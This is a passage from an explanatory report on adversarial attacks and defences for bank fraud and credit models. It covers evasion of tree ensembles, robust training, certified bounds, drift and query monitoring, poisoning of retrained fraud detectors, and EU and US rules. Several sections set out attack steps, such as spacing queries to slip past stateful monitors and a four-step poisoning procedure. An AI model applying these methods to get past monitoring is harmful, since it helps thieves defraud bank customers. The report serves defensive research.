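1. Each split has a variable that is 1 if the record meets its condition and 0 if not. Constraints keep these consistent, so a payment below 400 is also below 500.
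2. Each leaf (an end point of a tree) has a variable that is 1 if the record reaches it. Exactly one leaf per tree can have a 1.
3. The values of the chosen leaves must add up to a score on the other side of the threshold.
4. Among all the solutions, the solver looks for the one closest to the original record.

The program can also include rules for valid records, such as requiring each payment to have exactly one card type. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large instance quickly, but in practice the solver handled ordinary models in an acceptable time.

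Kantchelian and colleagues used the exact search on a boosted model and a random forest that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s. Both were easier to fool than the linear models, the neural network and the other classifiers in the test, by all four measures of distance. In the bank-transfer experiment, by contrast, the random forest held up best under black-box attack, but that attacker relied on a surrogate and controlled only the amount and time of a transfer. The exact search had full access to the model and could change 784 pixels. A forest may therefore resist an outsider fairly well and still have many weak points that someone with a copy of it could find.

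### Choosing safer splits

Ordinary training chooses each split to separate the classes as cleanly as possible. Suppose the training data contain genuine payments of 100, 200, 300 and 495 and frauds of 505, 700, 800 and 900. A split at 500 classifies all eight correctly. But if an attacker can move any amount by up to 20 in either direction, the payments of 495 and 505 can both cross the split, leaving only six correct. A split at 400 wrongly flags the payment of 495, but no payment is close enough to cross it, so it classifies seven correctly with or without an attack.

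Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, build trees by choosing the split that performs best when the inputs are altered in the most harmful way. Any payment close enough to a split to cross it could end up on either side, so 30 such payments allow more than a billion outcomes, and training has to consider many possible splits. Their version for XGBoost therefore checks only four outcomes: no payment moves, all the nearby payments end up on the left, all end up on the right, or all change sides.

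One study trained boosted trees to resist altered inputs and tested them on 11 datasets, none of them financial. The average change needed to fool the model grew by a factor of 1.15 to 5.18. Accuracy stayed the same or rose on four datasets and fell on seven, in one case from 96.5% to 88.0%.

Allowing equal changes in both directions is too pessimistic for the eight payments above, since a thief who wants to avoid a limit has no reason to raise the amount. If amounts can only fall, the payment of 495 stays on the correct side of the cut at 500. That cut then gets seven payments right in the worst case and all eight when no amounts are altered, so moving it to 400 no longer helps.

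In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) set separate limits on how far an attacker can raise or lower each feature. An expert rates each change as having a negligible, low, medium or high cost to the attacker, and lower-cost changes get wider limits. For example, an expert might rate a 24-hour payment count as easy to raise, because a thief can add small payments, but hard to lower. When the method evaluates a split during training, it assigns each record that could cross the threshold within these limits to whichever side makes the split worse.

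Their test used spam links on Twitter. The table shows the average weighted size of the changes made by an exact attack, with harder changes given more weight and each feature scaled from 0 to 1. "Equal limits" refers to the method of Chen, Zhang and colleagues.

| Training | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| Equal limits of 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
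| Equal limits of 0.10 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |
| Cost-aware, first version | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| Cost-aware, second version | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 |

Chen, Wang and colleagues emphasise that their best model made evasion 10.6 times as expensive as ordinary training did. The model with equal limits of 0.10 made it over 15 times as expensive, but had a 12% false-alarm rate. The benefit of realistic limits is therefore a better compromise between the cost of evasion and the rate of false alarms. For example, the second cost-aware model beat the model with equal limits of 0.03 on all three measures.

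Training against a stronger attacker didn't always make evasion harder. As the researchers raised the limit on the lowest-cost changes from 0.12 to 0.32, and the other limits in proportion, the cost of evasion fell from 0.106 to 0.034 and false alarms rose to 9.6%. The robust models had 150 trees and the ordinary one had 30, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the splits.

### What a certified bound promises

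The experiments above measure success against particular attacks. A certified bound is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's decision on a given record, whatever method the attacker uses.

Andriushchenko and Hein calculate a bound on the score of boosted trees by finding the worst value that each tree can produce when the input changes within a set limit, then adding these values up. Suppose three trees produce a fraud score, and a total above zero means fraud. For one fraudulent payment, the lowest values the trees can produce within the limit are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. Even if the thief could get all three at once, the total would be 0.4, so the model would still flag the payment.

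If the total were −0.1, the payment might or might not be safe, because one tree's lowest value might require an amount below 490 and another's an amount above 510, and no payment can meet both conditions. The method gives an exact answer when each tree has a single split. Each tree then depends on only one feature, so the method can find the worst value of each feature separately and add up the results.

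Andriushchenko and Hein also choose splits during training to improve the bound. On handwritten digits, they proved that changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could cause errors on at most 12.5% of the test images. On small colour photographs, where they allowed changes of only up to about 0.03, the bound was 74.7%, which is valid but too high to guarantee much.

Simonetto and colleagues describe adversarial training as the only defence that researchers recognise as reliable. Where a certified bound applies, it is stronger evidence of robustness than a test against known attacks, because a better attack can't overturn it. The bound also holds if real records must obey rules that the calculation ignored, since those rules only reduce the attacker's choices.

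For a bank, the main difficulty is deciding what the limit should cover. Andriushchenko and Hein consider only continuous features, so their bound doesn't cover a thief who switches from one type of card to another. Lowering a payment's amount can also change a sum, an average and a ratio at once, perhaps by more than the limit on each. The proof also covers only whether a decision can change, not how well the model works, so a model that flags every payment would have a perfect bound for fraud.

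### From a changed payment to changed features

Melo and colleagues, at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, trained a boosted-tree model against changes to the raw payment. If a thief lowers a payment from 100 to 50, and the card's total for the last hour was 1,200, the method recalculates the total as 1,150, then updates the ratios and other features that depend on it.

Changing a payment's time is harder to handle because it can alter which other payments fall within the window. For busy merchants, the method uses the feature's average value at the new time, since one payment hardly affects it. For features based on only a few payments, a separate model estimates the new value. The researchers dropped the features that these models estimated poorly, with no significant loss of performance.

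Experts helped to set a penalty for each change. Disguising the network address adds 3 points, and disguising the location adds 4. Moving the payment by up to a week adds up to 18, and changing the amount adds up to 26. Replacing the card number but keeping the card's other details adds 33, while switching to a completely different card adds 49. The highest possible total is 100. Card switches are realistic because the fraudsters in Antom's payment histories swapped cards after a refusal.

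The data came from a payment network and included about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. The original model caught 58% of frauds at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Training then repeated four steps:

1. Select some of the frauds in the training data.
2. Search for the changes that lower each one's fraud score the most within the cost limit, and carry them through to the computed features.
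3. Update the model on data that include the altered frauds.
4. Attack the validation data again, and stop when performance no longer improves.

The researchers measured performance as the area under the ROC curve up to a false-alarm rate of 1%, since higher rates would produce too many alerts. Moderate attacks lowered the original model's performance by about 30%, a drop that adversarial training prevented. Under the most aggressive attacks, the original model did no better than guessing, while the adversarially trained models performed much better. Without an attack, the adversarially trained models did 4% to 7% worse than the original, and those trained against the strongest attacks lost the most. A 7% loss would reduce the original model's area from 0.42 to about 0.39.

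A model trained only on changes costing up to 30, too little to replace a card, resisted small attacks better than models trained on more expensive changes. A bank therefore can't just train for the largest budget and has to decide which attacks matter most.

This is the most relevant test for payment fraud because it uses real payments, a tree model and changes a thief could make. But the attacker could see the model's scores, and the same kind of search produced the training and test attacks. The cost of each change is also only an expert's estimate, which Melo and colleagues describe as illustrative.

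### False alarms, computing time and other attacks

The false-alarm rates in the spam experiment would overwhelm most fraud teams. A rise from 0.9% to 4.1% would add 32,000 false alarms per million genuine payments. A bank that can check only a fixed number of alerts would have to raise its threshold, and so would miss more fraud.

The Feedzai results give a rough estimate of when adversarial training is worth this loss in performance. Suppose a fall in the performance measure means an equal fall in the fraud caught, and that the trained model loses nothing more under attack. The original model loses 30% on attacked frauds, and the trained model loses 4% to 7% on all frauds. Adversarial training then catches more fraud only if attacked frauds make up more than about 13% to 23% of the total. If the trained model also loses performance under attack, the share has to be higher. Sophisticated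 optimised attacks are probably not that common, but changes such as switching cards may be.

Training also takes longer. With ten gradient steps per attack, each altered record needs ten extra calculations, so adversarial training of a network can take about eleven times as long. For trees, Chen, Wang and colleagues rule out training on exact attacks, because finding a single altered record can take up to an hour. The training time of Andriushchenko and Hein's method grows with the square of the number of records, so ten times as much data takes about a hundred times as long. A bank would need this extra time whenever it retrained the model.

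The most serious risk is that training leaves the model weak against attacks it did not include, or makes it weaker. Kantchelian and colleagues attacked all 11,876 of their training images before adding each of 1,000 trees, and let the attack change up to 28 pixels by any amount. The resulting model resisted changes to a few pixels better than any other they tested, and its error rate on unaltered images fell slightly. But small changes spread over many pixels fooled it more easily than they had fooled the original model. A fraud model trained only against large changes to one or two fields might develop a similar weakness.

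Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that this failure may come from the earliest trees, which remain in the finished model but never learn from the attacks that appear later in training. The Feedzai method also adds trees to an existing model, so it could have the same problem. Robust splitting avoids this problem by taking the attacker into account from the first tree.

Protection sometimes extends to attacks not used in training. The cost-aware spam models also became harder to fool as measured by two standard distances not used in their training. On TabularBench's phishing data, a TabNet model adversarially trained with synthetic records still detected over 40% of malicious links when the attacker's limit was ten times the usual one, but it detected none when adversarially trained without those records.

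Dyrmishi and colleagues recommend testing defended models with attacks tailored to their defences. For the Feedzai model, such a test could add small payments before the main one, which would change the card's counts and averages in ways that altering a single payment can't.

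## Input checks, monitoring and human review

Even a well-trained model misses some altered inputs, so a bank also relies on other checks. Some reject a record before the model scores it. Others look for patterns across many records, and people then review a small part of the output.

### Impossible records and outside evidence

A validity rule rejects a record that can't be genuine, such as a loan whose instalment doesn't match its amount, rate and term. This stops careless attacks but not those that obey the rules, as FraudBench's results for Lending Club showed. Rejecting a record is safer than clipping, which trims an extreme value and lets the record through.

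Sometimes a bank can remove the weak point altogether. If the lender calculates the instalment itself, the applicant has no instalment field to alter.

Similar rules help with documents. Suppose a payslip shows gross pay of 2,900, deductions of 760 and net pay of 2,140. If altered pixels make the software read the net pay as 3,140, the figures no longer add up, so the attacker has to change a second number. Pintore and colleagues found that changing two answers at once was much harder than changing one. However, a forger can simply print three figures that agree.

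Comparing a document with an outside record helps detect both forgeries and adversarial changes. If the applicant's employer pays 2,140 into a bank account each month, a payslip that shows 3,140 is suspect whether someone forged it, altered its pixels or hid text in the file. Comparing two parts of the same page, such as the amounts in digits and words on a check, gives weaker evidence because the attacker can alter both. The lender also has to get the outside record directly from its source, since an applicant who forges a payslip can forge a bank statement to match.

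None of the document attacks described earlier had to pass a check against outside records, so their success rates overstate the danger to a lender that makes such checks. But honest applicants' documents may not match those records either, for example when they start a new job or split their salary between two accounts. Payments are harder to check this way because usually only the cardholder knows whether a purchase was genuine, so the closest equivalent is a phone call from an investigator to the cardholder.

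### Looking for repeated attempts

An attacker searching for a model's decision boundary sends many inputs that differ only slightly, such as transfers of €1,500, €1,490 and €1,480 to the same new recipient. Query monitoring stores recent inputs and raises an alert when a new one is too similar to several earlier ones.

Most of the evidence on monitors that flag suspiciously similar queries comes from images. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) showed that such a monitor could detect standard query-based attacks on an image classifier. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) then presented attacks that defeated several of these monitors. The attacker first tests how similar two queries can be without raising an alert, then keeps later queries far enough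 apart. This raised the attacks' success rate from almost zero to almost 100% on several datasets.

A bank's model is harder to query repeatedly than an online image service because each query needs a card or an account, and automatic checks limit how often a fraudster can use each one. But Lunghi and colleagues point out that a fraudster with enough cards could study the model using each card only once. They also note that ZOO, one of the attacks that Cartella and colleagues adapted, was designed to make fewer queries partly to avoid detection.

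Monitoring therefore has to link attempts by more than the card number. The fraudsters in Antom's payment histories changed cards and devices but nearly always returned to the same merchant. Grouping attempts by merchant would link the fraudsters' payments, but it would also include payments from the merchant's honest customers. No monitor of this kind can detect an attacker who tests payments on a surrogate model and sends only the final version.

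### Changes in scores and features over time

Drift monitoring compares the model's recent scores and inputs with those from an earlier period. A common measure in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). It divides the scores into bands and compares the share e of records that each band used to hold with the share a that it holds now:

PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a / e).

Analysts often treat a score distribution as stable if its population stability index (PSI) is below 0.1. Suppose 97% of 100,000 payments normally have low scores, 2% have medium scores and 1% have high scores. An attack then moves 100 frauds from the high band to the low one, so the shares become 97.1%, 2% and 0.9%. The high band has lost a tenth of its payments, but the PSI is only about 0.0001, a thousandth of the threshold.

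The number of high scores is a better signal here, because it falls from 1,000 to 900. If payments were independent, chance would usually move it by only about 30. Real payment volumes vary more, for example around holidays and sales. An attacker who adds new low-scoring frauds instead of disguising existing ones also won't lower the number.

A bank can detect extra transfers that barely change its overall total by monitoring narrower groups of transfers. If it normally has 200 transfers a day of €900 to €1,000 to new recipients, 100 extra ones raise that count by half. But if it monitors 1,000 such groups, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, it will get about ten false alarms daily. Zeng and colleagues' survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* lists the robustness of monitoring signals among the open problems in financial AI.

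### The payments that nobody reviews

The most direct way to measure a fraud model is to compare its scores with actual outcomes, which the bank learns late. An investigator may label a flagged payment within a day, but if the model misses a fraud, the bank usually finds out only when the customer complains, which can take weeks. Many cases of money laundering have no victim to complain, so the bank may never learn the correct label.

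Limited review capacity makes evasion easier. Suppose a team can check 1% of 100,000 payments. If it reviews the 1,000 with the highest fraud scores, it misses an evasive payment ranked 1,001st. An attacker therefore only needs to get a fraudulent payment's score below that of the 1,000th-ranked payment, even if it still looks suspicious.

Suppose there are 120 frauds, of which 80 are in the top 1,000. At first the bank knows only about those 80, so the model appears to have caught every fraud. After 30 customers complain about missed ones, recall appears to be 80 out of 110, or 73%, though the true figure is 67%. A successful attack can therefore make a model look better for a while, because the frauds it hides are also missing from the early statistics.

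Random sampling below the threshold gives the bank some labels that don't depend on the model's score or on complaints, but it is a poor way to catch fraud. With 40 frauds among the 99,000 unread payments, a random sample of 100 has about a 4% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 1,000 has a 33% chance. Even if the sample of 1,000 contained no fraud, the unread payments could plausibly include up to about 300 frauds.

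Sampling more heavily just below the threshold is more efficient if frauds are concentrated there. If 20 of the 40 missed frauds are among the payments ranked 1,001st to 5,000th, a sample of 100 from that group has a 39% chance of including at least one. But this sample would miss frauds whose scores an attack has pushed far below the threshold, so the bank should also sample some lower-ranked payments. With a fixed number of reviewers, each sampled payment replaces one with a higher score, so the bank detects slightly less fraud but learns more about what it misses.

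### When missed frauds become training data

A missed fraud can also affect the next version of the model. If nobody reports it, the bank stores it as a genuine payment and trains on it. For example, after several missed transfers of €1,900 to new foreign recipients, a retrained model may start to accept transfers of €2,500.

At the Politecnico di Milano, Paladini, Monti and colleagues, in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), simulated such a poisoning attack over two months. They used about 476,000 transfers from an Italian bank, most of them genuine, and added synthetic frauds to the small number of real ones. The attacker had taken over 30 customers' accounts and could read their past transfers. The attack had four steps:

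1. Design transfers that resemble each customer's usual amounts and times.
2. Test them on a surrogate. If it rejects one, lower the amount and try again, and give up if the amount becomes too small to be worth stealing.
3. Send the transfers that pass. If the bank flags one, it protects the customer and the attack on that account ends.
4. Wait for the bank to retrain on the transfers it missed, then repeat the process with larger or more frequent transfers.

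The black-box attacker trained an XGBoost surrogate on older data from the same bank, and the surrogate rejected about nine in ten of the planned transfers. The table shows the results for the attacker's greediest strategy when the bank retrained every two weeks, averaged over three simulations. The last two columns cover the defence described below. The support vector machine (SVM) in this test uses a linear boundary to separate frauds from genuine transfers.

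| Detector | Stolen | Victims detected | Stolen, with defence | Victims detected, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | €62,549 | 84% | €54,517 | 90% |
| Random forest | €65,107 | 91% | €4,330 | 98% |
| Logistic model | €238,913 | 70% | €36,243 | 92% |
| XGBoost | €264,530 | 71% | €0 | 100% |
| Neural network | €273,443 | 60% | €151,071 | 76% |
| SVM | €349,876 | 57% | €30,637 | 96% |

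The random forest eventually detected fraud against 91% of the victims, but the attacker still stole about €2,200 per victim. The white-box attacker was never detected and stole up to €1,029,231 from customers protected by the SVM.

It is unclear how much of this loss came from poisoning, because Paladini and colleagues report no comparison with a detector that was not retrained. Based on the study's poisoning rates, only about 55 to 113 fraudulent transfers entered the bank's data in the simulations in the table, or roughly 0.01% to 0.02% of the total, which fits Lunghi and colleagues' doubts about poisoning. Missed transfers also enter the customer's history immediately, so the thief's account is no longer a new recipient and the customer's average transfer rises. Later transfers might therefore pass even if the bank never retrained its detector.

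*Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Ventura, 2022), a master's thesis from the same university, gave the attacker control of more fields, including the recipient's account and the IP address. The black-box attacker targeted only 15 customers but stole up to €1.76 million from the Italian ones when the bank retrained weekly. White-box attackers stole much more when the bank retrained weekly instead of every two weeks. With active learning, for example, the loss rose from €2.1 million to €10.6 million. Ventura attributes the increase to faster poisoning, but the attacker also steals more after each update, and weekly retraining allows more rounds of theft.

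Neither study accounts for customers who notice that money is missing. The €1.76 million loss is about €160,000 per victim if 11 of the 15 were Italian, as the detection rates imply. Most people would complain long before losing that much, and the bank would then correct the labels. Poisoning may be more realistic in AML, where the customer is often the launderer and has no reason to report a missed case.

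A bank could also allow time for complaints before training the model on a payment as genuine, but the model would then adapt more slowly when customers change their habits.

### Artificial frauds as a defence

The defence proposed by Paladini and colleagues creates artificial frauds from genuine transfers. It keeps the amount and time, which a careful thief would imitate, and changes details that are harder to imitate, such as the recipient and the internet connection. In one example, a €3,100 transfer to an Italian account, confirmed by text message, becomes an unconfirmed transfer of the same amount to a Spanish account. If the current detector accepts the altered transfer, the bank labels it as fraud, puts it in the training data in place of the original and retrains the detector.

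This defence prevented most of the theft for four of the six detectors in the table. It worked mainly by catching the first transfers before they entered the training data. When an attacker got through, the defence helped less. With the SVM, the amount stolen grew by an average of 204% a week, compared with 105% without the defence, although the total was 91% lower. Against white-box attackers who knew about the defence, losses fell by between 18% and 84%, depending on the detector and the attacker's strategy.

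The results for active learning are less clear. The defence lowered the loss by 13% in the table but raised it by 32% for the most cautious strategy. Each result is an average of only three simulations with randomly chosen victims. The researchers also tested two anomaly detectors as alternative defences, and average black-box losses ranged from 19% lower to 46% higher than without a detector. They attribute these differences to the choice of victims, so the changes for active learning could also be due to chance.

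Anomaly detection failed because the attacker's transfers were designed to look ordinary. For the neural network, adversarial training with FGSM raised the average black-box loss by 13%, while the artificial frauds lowered it by 57%. FGSM changes the computed features directly, so it probably produces records unlike those a thief's transfers would create.

The defence also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector, and the detectors already flagged far more transfers than most banks could check. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is typical in the study, 100,000 transfers would produce about 5,000 false alarms without the defence and between 5,700 and 9,100 with it. A team that can review only 1,000 alerts would have to set a much higher threshold, which would let more of the attacker's transfers through. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much money the defence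 would save at realistic review capacity.

### Legal and supervisory requirements

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and secure, where appropriate through measures against adversarial examples and data poisoning. Annex III classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. Article 15 therefore applies to a lender's credit model, but this Annex III entry does not extend it to a bank's card-fraud model. A document classifier may also fall outside Article 15, because the Act's recitals give sorting incoming documents as an example of a narrow procedural task that need not count as high-risk.

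These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them for many high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment. The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

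US supervisors rely on more general guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on AML models. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, monitoring its performance and having independent experts challenge the model. Its sections on testing, validation and monitoring list changes in products, clients and markets as reasons a model may stop working as expected, but don't mention deliberate attacks.

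The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. It excludes simple rule-based processes and generative AI, so it covers a bank's XGBoost fraud model but not the validity rules applied before it or a vision-language model that reads payslips. The OCC, one of the issuing agencies, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI.

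A separate framework from the OCC (2026) covers some of what the joint guidance leaves out. It helps examiners assess banks' use of AI, which the OCC calls "Super Intelligence", in areas including credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. It applies mainly to generative AI and AI agents. Its sixteen components include testing, cybersecurity, performance monitoring and human control, and it suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm. State supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, have their own questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

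A bank can use NIST's 2025 taxonomy as a list of attacks to test. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It covers evasion, poisoning and prompt injection, so it applies to both fraud models and document readers. The taxonomy is voluntary and doesn't specify how many attacks a model must withstand.
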